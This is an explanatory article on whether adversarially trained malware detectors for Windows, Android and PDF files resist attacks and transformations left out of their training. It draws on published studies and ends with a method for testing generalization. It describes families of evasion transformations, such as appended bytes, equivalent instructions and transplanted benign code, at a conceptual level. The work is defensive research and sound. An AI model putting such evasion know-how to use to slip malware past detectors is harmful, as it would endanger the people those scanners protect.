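# Do Adversarially Trained Malware Detectors Withstand Changes and Attackers They Were Not Trained On?

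## What a hardened malware detector is trained against

Malware detection is the task of deciding whether a program is harmful, ideally before anyone runs it. The older method compares files with signatures, which are rules that analysts write by hand to match known malware. Raff, Barker and colleagues noted in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) that these rules often miss new malware, even when it does the same things as old malware. To get around this, developers train a machine learning model on a large collection of programs labelled malicious or harmless, then use it to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to be malicious. A dynamic detector works from a record of what the program does when it runs in a sealed test environment, while a static detector examines only the file. Static detectors need fewer resources to run and often come first in a chain of checks,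 so an attacker has to get past them even if other checks follow.

That gives malware authors a reason to alter their programs until a static detector classifies them as benign. The alteration has to be a functionality-preserving transformation, a change that doesn't affect what the program does when run, because malware that no longer works is useless to its author. One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes such altered programs, labels them malicious, and trains the detector on them alongside ordinary examples. The result is called a hardened detector. It usually does better against alterations like the ones in its training. Whether it does better against anything else depends a good deal on what the training contained.

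### From a file to a verdict

MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues built for Windows programs, reads raw bytes. It takes in up to 2 MB of a file, padding shorter files and truncating longer ones (*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, 2018). Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, but bytes with close values, such as 65 and 66, are not similar in any useful sense, so the network first replaces each byte with a vector of 8 numbers that it learns in training. Then 128 filters pass over the file in non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes. Each filter responds to some pattern, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response across the file. The last layers combine these 128 values into an estimated probability that the file is malicious. The version that *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) examines classifies a file as malware if that probability is 0.5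 or more.

Raff and colleagues chose to keep the maximum so that a pattern would count wherever it appeared, because the parts of a Windows file can sit in almost any order as long as the pointers between them are right. The drawback is that a strong response to bytes that somebody added counts as much as a response to code that the program runs.

Byte-reading detectors have since moved towards transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) still describes input length as a major challenge, since inputs can exceed several million bytes. Other Windows detectors don't read raw bytes. One covered in the survey *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) uses 2,381 measurements chosen by engineers, including header properties, sections and the outside functions that a program imports.

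Android detectors in the style of DREBIN read a list of yes/no features instead. DREBIN is both a detector and the collection of 129,013 Android apps that came with it, 5,560 of them malicious. Each feature records whether an app has some property, such as requesting the camera, calling a function that reads the device's identity, or containing a particular network address. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used all 545,333 of these features, more than half of them network addresses. Each app is represented as a row of ones and zeros, with an average of 48 ones.

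The original DREBIN detector is a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present in an app. Grosse and colleagues used a neural network with two outputs, for "harmless" and "malicious", that sum to one, and took the larger as the verdict. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) say DREBIN's features are still the de facto standard in Android research, and they use only the 10,000 most informative.

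Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a file. Because scanners check mostly harmless files, they need a low rate of false alarms. Researchers therefore tend to fix the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless files flagged, and report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of malware caught at that threshold. The clean TPR is the TPR on unaltered malware. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues started from a MalConv model with a clean TPR of 96.08% at an FPR of 0.1%.

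Attacks are measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of malware detected before alteration that evades detection after it. If a detector catches 96 of 100 malicious programs and 24 of those 96 evade it after alteration, the ASR is 25%. Comparing two detectors fairly requires a more careful count. Neither ASR nor clean TPR means much without the other. When Lucas and colleagues hid a random quarter of each program's executable bytes from the detector, the ASR of one attack fell from 86% to 65%, but the clean TPR also fell, from 96% to 56%.

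### What an attacker can change

A detector computes its score from numbers extracted from the program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this extraction as a function φ that maps a program *z*, in the problem space, to a list of numbers *x* = φ(*z*), in the feature space. A feature-space attack edits *x* directly, while a problem-space attack edits *z*, which changes *x* in turn.

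The difference matters much more for programs than for images. A picture with slightly different pixel values is still a picture, but changing one byte of a program arbitrarily may stop it working, as Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*. Switching a DREBIN feature from 1 to 0 may mean deleting the function that does the harm. In general, nobody can run φ backwards, because an edited list of numbers may correspond to many programs or to none that works. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Code that an attacker adds for one feature also tends to bring in others, which they call side-effect features.

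They also set four conditions for a realistic change. The attacker must be able to make it, the program must still behave as before, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and routine cleaning before detection must not undo it. Grosse and colleagues' attack, which only adds entries to an app's manifest (the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions), preserves behaviour but does badly on the last condition, because a simple check for unused permissions can remove the additions. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers either rely on transformations that should preserve behaviour by construction or test whether the outputs match.

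The transformations fall into families, which are groups of changes that work in the same way. Lucas and colleagues describe the families in the table that apply to Windows programs, and McFadden and colleagues describe the transplants, which are the usual choice on Android.

| Transformation family | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Appended or unused bytes | Bytes at the end of the file or in regions that never execute | Every instruction |
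| File headers and sections | The file's description of its own layout, such as section names, the number of sections or a checksum | The instructions that run |
| Equivalent instructions | Single instructions, their order where order is irrelevant, and the registers (the processor's working slots) that they use | File size and the result of the code |
| Relocated code | The position of a block of instructions, with inert instructions in the space it leaves | What the block computes |
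| Control flow | The apparent paths through the code, for instance through a branch whose outcome is fixed but hard to infer without running it | The work the program does |
| Transplanted harmless code | Self-contained pieces of benign apps, and the features they bring | The original malicious code |

The capability set is all the transformations an attacker can apply. A budget usually limits how much the attacker may change. Lucas and colleagues let appended bytes and relocated code enlarge a file by 1%, 3% or 5%, and Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 added features. Replacing instructions with equivalents needs no such budget, because a program has only so many instructions with equivalents.

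Changing a program can affect a detector's verdict only if it changes the detector's input. Swapping two registers changes bytes throughout a function, which MalConv takes as input, but it would not change a list of permissions and network addresses. McFadden and colleagues encountered this with RAMDA, an Android feature set of only 379 entries, where many transplants can leave every entry unchanged.

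How well an attacker can choose among the available changes depends on their access to the detector. With white-box access, the attacker can see the detector's internals and calculate which changes would lower its score. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, which in the strictest version means the verdict without a score. Developers have white-box access to the detectors they harden, so McFadden and colleagues train with white-box attacks and use black-box attacks to estimate what an outsider could do.

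### The training objective

Grosse and colleagues tried a simple form of adversarial training on malware in 2016. They attacked their DREBIN network, then trained it for one more round with the altered feature lists included and labelled malicious. With 100 altered examples, the same attack's success rate fell from 73% to 67% for one network. With more examples, it rose again to as much as 79%. The researchers suggested repeating the cycle, with fresh altered examples for each new version of the network. Later work does this and reduces the success rate much more.

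The goal of that repeated cycle has a standard mathematical form, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out for image classifiers. For malware, with the symbols slightly changed from those of McFadden and colleagues, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

- θ stands for the detector's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *f*<sub>θ</sub> for the detector with those parameters.
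- *D* is the source of training examples. Each example is a pair: *x*, the features of a program, and *y*, its correct label. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over such pairs.
- Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed alterations, meaning every version of *x* that the attacker could reach with the capability set and within the budget. In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, it contains φ(**T**(*z*)) for every permitted sequence of transformations **T**.
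- *x*′ is one member of that set.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label.

The inner part of adversarial training searches for the altered version of each program that gives the detector its highest loss. The outer part adjusts the detector to minimize the average of these losses. Lucas and colleagues add a second term for unaltered programs, which make up half of each training batch, so that the detector still recognizes ordinary malware.

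Δ(*x*) specifies everything the detector should withstand. For images, researchers can describe this set in one line, for example as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. For programs, the set is an enormous and irregular collection of working files. Nobody can list them all or be confident of having found the one the detector handles worst.

### One attack in place of the worst case

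Developers instead run a particular attack and train on whatever it produces. Even this takes a lot of computing. Lucas and colleagues started from an instruction-replacement attack that took 4,424 seconds per program on average. Going through their training data once needed 55,000 batches of four altered programs each, or about 31 years of computing. They sped up the code, spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes, and stopped each training attack after 1, 3, 5 or 10 passes over the program. The attacks they used for testing made up to 200 passes.

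Call the output of the training attack *A*(*x*). Since *A*(*x*) is one member of Δ(*x*), its loss can equal the worst loss but never exceed it:

$$L\big(f_\theta(A(x)),\,y\big)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)$$

Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst loss. This bound can fall a long way while the worst loss stays the same, if the attack does not find the worst alterations.

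Training on a shorter version of an attack is sometimes enough to protect a detector from the full version. The relocation attack succeeded against Lucas and colleagues' original model 90% of the time. Training on a single pass of the attack lowered this to 30%, and training on ten passes lowered it to 9%, even though the test attacks ran far longer. The training attack did have to target the detector, since training on randomly relocated code only lowered the success rate to 78%.

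McFadden and colleagues show how the substitution can fail. They gave two attacks the same collection of transplantable code, so that Δ(*x*) was identical and only the search differed. One attack, APG, is greedy and ranks transplants by how much they contribute to lowering the score. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to find a general policy for choosing them. After seven detectors were trained for 15 rounds on APG's output, APG succeeded against them 35.6% of the time on average, and REPLICANT succeeded 62.4% of the time. When the detectors were trained on REPLICANT's output instead, the success rates were 16.3% for APG and 9.9% for REPLICANT.

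Their explanation is that a greedy search keeps returning to a small part of the capability set, so the detector learns to handle little else, whereas a policy that is still learning tries many routes. This seems right but incomplete, because the effect of a narrow search evidently also depends on the model, which the averages hide. For the random forest, a detector that takes a vote among many decision trees, training on APG left an ASR of 7.8% for APG and 77.4% for REPLICANT. For DeepDrebin, a neural network, the two figures were close, at 13.6% and 12.1%. And one detector trained on REPLICANT's output still let APG through 51.2% of the time.

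### Four kinds of generalization

A claim that a hardened detector "generalizes" can mean at least four things, depending on what differs between training and test.

The mildest case is generalization to new malware under the same attack, with the capability set and the search unchanged. A detector can still fail here if its altered training examples all derive from a few originals, because it can memorise the bytes that no transformation touches and recognise those. Lucas and colleagues guarded against this by preparing 126,009 programs for alteration, whereas earlier work had used 200. In a related failure that image researchers call robust overfitting, robustness on unseen examples declines as training continues.

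The comparison of APG with REPLICANT measures how well a detector generalizes to an attacker that uses the same transformations but searches through them differently.

Δ(*x*) differs from the one in training when the attacker uses new transformations or new combinations. The attacker may use a family of transformations that the developer left out, or may combine changes that appeared only one at a time in the training examples. The training objective offers no guarantee against these attacks, since its minimum and maximum both refer to the old set. Any protection has to come from something the old and new alterations have in common.

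The last kind concerns an adaptive attacker, who designs or reruns the attack against the hardened detector itself. It can overlap with any of the other three. Lucas and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues both rerun their white-box attacks on each hardened model, so even their same-attack results include a basic form of adaptation. Replaying files made to fool another detector involves no such adaptation, and the difference can be large. In McFadden and colleagues' black-box tests on unhardened detectors, files made to evade a substitute model evaded the real target 43.3% of the time. The same learned attack succeeded 78.8% of the time when it could query the target up to twenty times per program and keep adjusting.

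## Why robustness to one kind of change may not carry over

Adversarial training adjusts a detector until it catches the altered programs in its training set. A detector can usually do this in more than one way, and detectors that do equally well on those programs can behave very differently on alterations left out of training. A detector small enough to work out by hand shows how.

### An invented detector

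A hypothetical detector checks a file for three features, adds up the weights of those present, and flags the file if the total is 2 or more. A suspicious feature, *m*, adds 4. Two harmless-looking features, *a* and *c*, subtract 3 each. A malicious file has only *m*, so it scores 4 and the detector flags it. A legitimate installer has all three features and scores 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the detector lets it through.

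The attacker can use two transformation families. Family A adds *a* to the malware, and family B adds *c*. Either is enough to evade the detector, because 4 − 3 = 1.

Now suppose the developer trains the detector on malware altered with family A. Training might change the weight of *a* to 0 and the weight of *c* to −6. Malware altered with A then scores 4, the installer still scores −2, and the detector classifies every file in its training set correctly. But the score of malware altered with B falls from 1 to −2. This malware already evaded the detector before the training, and now it is further below the threshold.

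Weights of −1.5 for both features would catch malware altered with A or B alone, with a score of 2.5, though malware with both additions would still get through with a score of 1. But nothing in the training set favours these weights. The usual loss functions reward scores that are well clear of the threshold. Weights of 0 and −6 put the original malware, the malware altered with A and the installer 2, 2 and 4 points clear of it, while weights of −1.5 put them 2, 0.5 and 1 points clear. Training would therefore tend to produce the detector with weights of 0 and −6, which fails against B.

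The developer could also make the detector ignore *a* and *c*. It would then catch the malware no matter how the attacker altered it, but it would also flag the installer.

| File | Features | Original weights (*a* −3, *c* −3) | Trained on A (*a* 0, *c* −6) | Equal weights (−1.5 each) | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | *m* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Malware altered with A | *m*, *a* | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
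| Malware altered with B | *m*, *c* | 1 | −2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Malware altered with both | *m*, *a*, *c* | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Installer | *m*, *a*, *c* | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

### Feature collisions

The last two rows of the table are the same in every column, and they would be the same for any other choice of weights. This isn't a weakness of linear detectors. If an altered malicious program *P*′ and a harmless program *Q* have the same features, then any detector *f* that reads only those features gives them the same score:

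$$\varphi(P') = \varphi(Q)\ \Rightarrow\ f(\varphi(P')) = f(\varphi(Q))$$

A bigger network or more training cannot separate the two. The developer has to accept either the missed malware or the false alarm, or find another feature that differs between them.

Collisions therefore limit how much robustness is possible. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) define a detector as robust to a set *M* of transformations if no sequence of them turns a program that it flags into one that it doesn't. By that definition, the detector trained on A is robust when *M* contains only family A. When *M* contains both families, no detector that reads these three features can be robust and also tell the malware from the installer.

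*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF is a collection of objects arranged roughly as a tree. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, record which paths through that tree a file contains, but they consider only common paths (6,087 for SL2013 and 961 for Hidost). In an attack called Reverse Mimicry, the attacker inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. Some of the resulting files held the script at paths that neither detector reads, so they had nearly the same features as the harmless originals. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors of this type may be inherently difficult to harden.

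### Reliance on other features the attacker can change

Most failures probably don't involve a collision. In the invented detector, training on A left a good way of catching B, but the detector relied on *c* instead. Results on real detectors look similar, although they come from measuring attacks, not from tracking how the weights change.

Tong and colleagues hardened their detectors by retraining them on the output of EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF and checks in a sandbox that the file is still malicious. SL2013 at first withstood the attack on 16% of 100 test files. After ten rounds of retraining, it withstood the attack on 96% and did about as well as before on unaltered files. Hidost's success rate against the attack rose from 2% to 98%.

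Despite these very good results, the retrained detectors did badly against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless-looking features to add, had a 100% evasion rate in most cases. It edited the list of features without building the actual PDFs, though adding the corresponding objects to a file should be possible. Training on EvadeML evidently did not prepare the detectors for an attack that adds different things, even though EvadeML looks like a demanding attack to train on, since it can delete and swap objects while most others can only insert them.

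Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues found the same kind of failure on Android in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, results revised November 2025). They used two attacks that produce working apps. PK-Greedy, a white-box attack, searches greedily for the harmless code that most lowers the detector's score. EvadeDroid, a black-box attack, uses only the detector's verdicts. The researchers measured robust accuracy, the share of altered malware that a detector still catches. For a neural network that uses DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy's output gave a robust accuracy of 63.6% against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on EvadeDroid's output gave 17.7% against EvadeDroid and 0% against PK-Greedy.

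PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid differ in both their transformations and their search methods, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more. But a developer who tested the network only against PK-Greedy would have badly misjudged its robustness.

### Features tied to malicious function

If training shifts a detector's reliance from one changeable feature to another, an obvious remedy is to have it rely on features the attacker can't change. Tong and colleagues call these features conserved, meaning that changing one on its own would stop the malware from doing its harm. In a PDF, a path to a script that runs when someone opens the file is likely to be conserved, whereas a record of the author's name is not.

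To find conserved features, the researchers deleted one object at a time from a malicious PDF and ran what was left in the sealed environment. If the file still behaved maliciously, the corresponding feature was not conserved. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they replaced the deleted object with its counterpart from a harmless PDF and ran the file again, in case the file needed some object in that place but not that particular one. They counted the feature as conserved if the malicious behaviour disappeared both times.

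The conserved features differed from file to file, so the researchers combined the lists. They dropped a feature, and any features that depended on it, if it was non-conserved in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 out of 135 for PDFRate-B, a detector that uses yes/no features of a PDF's content.

Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When the researchers used a standard method to pick the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all 8 conserved ones. This makes sense, because a feature can separate malware from harmless files well just because malware authors are careless. Many of them leave the author's name blank, for example, but could easily fill it in. Conversely, a conserved feature may be common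 in harmless files too, as *m* is in the installer.

For that last reason, conserved features make a poor detector on their own. A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features, which roughly corresponds to the "both ignored" column of the table, withstood every EvadeML attack. But at a threshold that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of unaltered malware.

Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and trained on altered feature lists instead of altered PDFs, letting the training attack change anything except the conserved features. Robustness to EvadeML rose from 16% to 87% on SL2013 and from 2% to 100% on Hidost. When the training attack could change conserved features too, robustness reached 62% on SL2013 and 70% on Hidost. The restricted method also did less damage to performance on unaltered files.

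The restriction probably helps by keeping impossible examples out of the training set. With the invented detector, an attack that can remove *m* produces "malware" with no suspicious features, which the developer then labels malicious. A detector trained on such examples has to either miss some of them or raise false alarms. Keeping *m* fixed prevents this while still letting the attack add *a*, *c* or both.

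This freedom also seems to explain the wider protection. Detectors trained with conserved features held fixed withstood MalGAN every time, while most of those trained on EvadeML's actual files failed completely. They also coped with attacks on the conserved features themselves. The researchers designed one attack to exploit a flaw in how PDFRate-B's software recognises keywords, so that it overlooked the conserved features. A detector using only those features caught none of these attacks, but the one trained with them held fixed withstood 98%.

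There are limits to how far this goes:

- The definition covers changes to one feature at a time. It does not rule out an attacker who removes a conserved feature and restores the malicious function by some other route.
- It applies to yes/no features. The researchers left open how to define conserved features for measurements such as sizes or counts.
- The choice of features matters in ways that are hard to predict. Holding only the script-related features fixed did better than the full list on SL2013 (100% against 87%) and much worse on Hidost (53% against 100%).
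- All the experiments were on PDFs, with a single method of retraining.

Later results on Android are mixed. Bostani and colleagues also trained detectors on direct edits to the feature list, without requiring that a working app could have the resulting features. Training on one such attack, JSMA, gave the DREBIN network a robust accuracy of 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. This protected more broadly than training on either attack's real output, which agrees with the PDF results. But for a linear detector using the same features, training on JSMA gave a robust accuracy of 0.4% against each attack. The direction and size of the edits also affect how well edited feature lists substitute for altered programs.

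### Traces of the attack tool

A detector can also learn to recognise the tool that altered a file. Attack software tends to leave the same marks each time, such as a section in an unusual place or pieces of the same few harmless programs. If every training file with such a mark is malicious, the mark is an excellent feature, and the detector may learn little else from the altered examples. An attacker who uses different software then leaves no mark that the detector recognises. Learned detectors do pick up accidental patterns of this general kind. *How to train your antivirus* (Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors which work from records of a program's behaviour are vulnerable to spurious correlations as well as to evasion.

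Developers sometimes deliberately include traces of known alterations among a detector's features. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs by hand, including a missing digital signature and changes to the DOS stub, a small leftover program at the start of a Windows file. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs. A random forest using the 40 features had a robustness of 98.5%, compared with 81.0% for one using EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features.

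It's hard to know how much of this improvement comes from the traces, because the 40 features also include some that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections. All eight attacks came from one software package, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would do against alterations that leave different traces.

Some evidence suggests that traces don't explain everything. Lucas and colleagues trained one byte-reading detector on files with random bytes added at the end, and another on files where the attack had chosen the added bytes to mislead the detector. Both kinds of file have the same obvious trace, the added bytes. If learning to spot that trace were enough, both kinds of training should have worked. But training on random bytes lowered the attack's success rate only from 84% to 79%, while training on chosen bytes lowered it to 30%. So the second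 detector must have learned something about the content of the added bytes, although what it learned could still be specific to how this attack chooses them.

Lucas and colleagues also altered harmless programs, which made up 31,421 of the 101,164 training programs eligible for alteration. This makes alteration alone a much less reliable sign of malware. Altering harmless programs seems a sensible precaution for anyone who suspects that a detector is recognising the alteration tool.

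### Memorised parts of the source programs

Memorisation can also make a detector appear robust. A detector trained on many altered versions of only a few programs may learn to recognise the bytes that no transformation changes. Those bytes then serve as signatures for the training programs, and detecting altered versions of them is little evidence that the detector can recognise new malware.

Lucas and colleagues guarded against this, but they did not train a detector on only a few originals to test whether it happens. The PDF experiments come closer to testing it. Tong and colleagues generated the EvadeML examples for retraining from just 40 malicious files. If SL2013 had memorised those 40, it should have failed against altered versions of other files, but it withstood the attack on 96 of 100 files it had not seen.

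Memorisation therefore can't explain why the same detector failed against MalGAN. Memorised code is still a plausible explanation for detectors that read raw bytes, but these studies have not tested it. SL2013 receives only a list of paths that are present or absent, so it has much less to memorise than MalConv, which reads two million bytes.

### Why protection sometimes does carry over

The same reasoning implies that training on one attack should protect against another when both depend on the same features. Bostani and colleagues found several cases of this with RAMDA, the small Android feature set. In one, a neural network trained on EvadeDroid's output had a robust accuracy of 84.8% against EvadeDroid and 86.0% against PK-Greedy. On DREBIN features, training on EvadeDroid gave no protection against PK-Greedy.

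To find out why, they counted how often each attack altered each feature in training and in testing, and plotted the two counts against each other. In the RAMDA experiment, many of the features that both attacks altered most often in testing were also among those EvadeDroid altered most often in training. But the plots show only cases where protection carried over. A convincing test would also show little overlap where it didn't, such as in the DREBIN network.

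Protection on RAMDA was not equal in both directions. A network trained on PK-Greedy had a robust accuracy of 63.2% against PK-Greedy and 31.0% against EvadeDroid. Bostani and colleagues suggest that PK-Greedy uses the detector's internals to target a few weak points, while EvadeDroid searches without them and covers more of a small feature space. McFadden and colleagues similarly found that, for greedy search, the coverage of attack paths mattered as well as the capability set. Lucas and colleagues also found some shared protection between attacks that optimize blocks of bytes, even though the blocks go in different parts of the file.

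Gimenez and colleagues extend the idea of a shared mechanism by building it into the detector. An attacker without the source code can usually add to a program more easily than remove from it. For this reason, the researchers propose features that the attacker can only increase, together with a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises. No combination of additions can then lower the score. This guarantee covers every transformation in *M*, including ones absent from the training examples, as long as none of them lowers a feature.

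Many common features don't qualify. For example, an attacker who adds text to a file can lower a byte's share of the readable text, though not its count, so a detector that uses shares has no such guarantee.

A monotonic design can make a detector much worse at separating malware from harmless files. In the invented detector, it would forbid negative weights for *a* and *c*, so the detector would flag the installer. Gimenez and colleagues measured how well their detectors separated unaltered malware from harmless files on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. With the 40 chosen features, an ordinary neural network scored 89.9% and a monotonic one scored 69.0%. Harmless-looking features carry a lot of information, and a monotonic detector can't use them as evidence that a file is harmless.

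Their system ERDALT tries to recover some of that information by learning which combinations of features an attacker can only increase. Suppose a program can call either of two equivalent functions to create a file. An attacker can lower the count of one by switching to the other, but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so ERDALT can safely use the sum. With EMBER features, ERDALT scored 93.0% on the same scale and had 96.0% robustness, while an ordinary network scored 91.6% and had 82.0% robustness.

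ERDALT learns these combinations from examples of attacks, though, and its guarantee holds only if the examples show every effect that the attacker's transformations can have on the features. A transformation with some other effect may evade it, as it may evade any other hardened detector. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and report no test with an attack tool kept out of training.

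### Which factors mattered on Android

Bostani and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, training more than 1,000 models over six months. They used two collections of apps, two feature sets and three types of detector: a neural network, a decision tree and a linear model. They single out four factors.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the type of detector. The neural network generally became more robust with little loss in performance on unaltered apps, while the linear model often lost much more. On DREBIN features, the linear model's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number, fell from 86.1% to 72.6% under the most aggressive training. The researchers suggest that a linear model may lose earlier adjustments when it is trained on new altered examples. They illustrate this with a diagram and don't measure it directly, but it fits the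 invented detector, which uses a single weight for each feature across all files.

Training with too small a share of altered examples gave little robustness, while too large a share harmed performance on unaltered apps, especially for the linear model. The neural network tolerated a larger share and often benefited from it.

Adversarial training usually worked better with RAMDA's few, densely filled features than with DREBIN's many sparse ones. Of 20 networks trained on JSMA with different budgets, 17 scored above 50% on a measure of robustness gained against PK-Greedy when they used RAMDA features, compared with 12 when they used DREBIN features. A small feature set leaves an attacker fewer features to change, but it also gives the detector less information. Before any adversarial training, the neural network had an F1 score of 88.9% with DREBIN features and 82.8% with RAMDA features. Collisions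 are presumably part of the reason, since different files are more likely to look identical when the detector records less about them.

The researchers consider overlap between the features altered in training and those altered in the attack more important than a smooth decision boundary, where small changes to a file's features rarely alter the detector's verdict. Their clearest example is a decision tree that uses RAMDA features. When the training budget rose from 50 changes to 55, the tree's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, while its measured smoothness barely changed. At a budget of 60, robust accuracy recovered to 49.2%.

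Swings that large also call for caution about any single figure in the study. The researchers fixed the random choices in training instead of repeating each run, because repetition at this scale would have taken too long. They note that the same settings can give different F1 scores between runs. The gap between 63.6% and 0.3% is too large to dismiss as that kind of variation, but a difference of a few points between two training methods could easily be chance.

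## How to set up a test of generalization

The ASR of the training attack is a poor guide to how a hardened detector will do against anything else, as the PDF and Android detectors showed. A better test controls both what the detector learned from and what it then faces. The tester can work in this order:

1. Record everything the training attack could change and how it searched.
2. Keep whole transformation families out of training, as well as some of the malware.
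3. Vary one condition of the attack at a time.
4. Rerun every attack against the hardened detector itself.
5. Check that the altered programs still work.
6. Report the clean TPR at a fixed FPR beside every ASR.

### A record of the training attack

In *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) present EXE-scanner, an add-on that rechecks files that a Windows detector has passed as harmless. In the May 2025 revision, they trained it on 100,000 harmless files and 119,411 altered malicious ones. They left out unaltered malware because the main detector should already catch it.

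Eleven attacks produced the altered files. Listed by name, they look like a varied collection, but there is a lot of overlap in what they change:

- Three edit the old DOS header at the start of a file, and one of these also enlarges it.
- One fills unused space between sections and adds bytes at the end.
- One, called GAMMA, adds sections with content from harmless programs.
- The other six come from three tools (Gym-Malware, AMG and MAB-Malware) and choose from a wider range of changes, which includes header fields, new sections and appended bytes.

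The record should also include each attack's search method. The first four attacks use the detector's gradients, which measure how its score responds to each change. GAMMA uses a genetic algorithm. Five of the last six attacks use reinforcement learning, and the other picks changes at random.

With this record, a tester can tell whether an attack is new to the detector. Another tool that adds sections would not be new, even if it had a different name. The changes to executable code that Lucas and colleagues studied would be a better test, and Kozak and colleagues plan to try them.

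### Families left out of training

Most researchers test detectors on malware left out of training. To test how a detector handles unfamiliar alterations, the tester also has to leave an entire family of alterations out of training and then attack with it.

Removing one attack from training often doesn't remove the kind of change it makes. Seven of the eleven attacks behind EXE-scanner can add sections, so without GAMMA the training data would still contain many sections added by the other six. To keep added sections out of training, the tester would have to drop all seven attacks or stop them from making that change.

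The material that an attack inserts can also leak from training into the test. Kozak and colleagues describe the GAMMA attack as taking its content from a single pool of 1,500 harmless files. If training and test attacks share a pool, the detector may learn to recognise pieces of those files, and using a separate pool for each prevents this leak.

Two other detectors help with interpreting the result. A detector with no adversarial training shows how well the left-out attack works against an unprepared target, and one trained on the left-out family shows how much protection is possible. If even the second detector fails, the problem may be a feature collision or a weak training method, and the test reveals little about generalization. Swapping the training and test families also helps, because protection between EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy differed by direction.

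### One condition at a time

If a new attack evades a hardened detector more often than the training attack did, but has different transformations, a larger budget and a better search, nobody can tell which of these made the difference. McFadden and colleagues find this problem throughout research on Android evasion, where a paper often introduces a set of transformations and a search method together. A mediocre search can then look impressive because it has better transformations to choose from.

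They control for this through attacker parity, giving every attack the same set of capabilities and the same access to the detector. In their black-box tests, for example, no attack received more than verdicts from the real target. Any remaining difference in attack success rate (ASR) should then come from how the attacks search.

Giving each attack the same capability set works for comparing search methods. To compare transformation families, the tester instead keeps the search method fixed and changes the capability set.

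| What varies | What stays the same | What a higher ASR would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Transformations and search | Protection weakens beyond the amount of change seen in training |
| Search | Capability set, budget and access | The training attack missed some of the evasive versions |
| Family | Search, access and, as far as possible, budget | Protection depends on the kind of change |
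| Combination | The individual families and the total budget | The detector handles the changes separately but not together |
| Attacker knowledge | Capability set and budget | Part of the apparent robustness came from the attacker's lack of information |
| Date of the malware | Attack and detector | Protection depends on resemblance to older malware |

Budgets are hard to equate across attack families. In Kozak and colleagues' tests, MalConv detected 58.6% of files after an attack that changed 2,048 bytes of padding and unused space, but 45.0% after one that changed an average of 117 bytes of the header. Giving both attacks the same limit on changed bytes would therefore not make them equally strong. The tester can at least report how well each attack works against the unhardened detector.

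Malware authors can put any creation date they like in a file, so Kozak and colleagues dated each file by its first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They trained on files from before 2022 and tested on both older and newer ones. At a threshold that gave an FPR of 0.1% on the older files, one of their detectors, retrained from scratch with altered examples, caught 87.0% of the older altered malware and 7.8% of the newer.

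Detection of unaltered malware fell almost as far, from 82.4% to 6.0%, so this drop does not show a loss of robustness specifically. The detector had mostly stopped recognising newer malware, altered or not. The source of the malware may also have changed, since all the training malware came from one repository and the full collection drew on two.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) update a detector with 500 labelled files from one month and test it on the next month's malware. They repeat this for five pairs of months, which makes it less likely that one unusual batch of malware determines the result.

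### Attacks on the hardened detector

The tester has to run each attack again from the start against the hardened detector, not just replay files that evaded the detector before hardening.

The attack search used in testing should be at least as thorough as the one used in training. For their white-box attack, Li and colleagues used 5 search steps in training and 20 in testing, and they also tested some detectors with four times the training budget. McFadden and colleagues measure the gains from hardening with white-box attacks, because a black-box attack may fail only because it lacks information about the detector.

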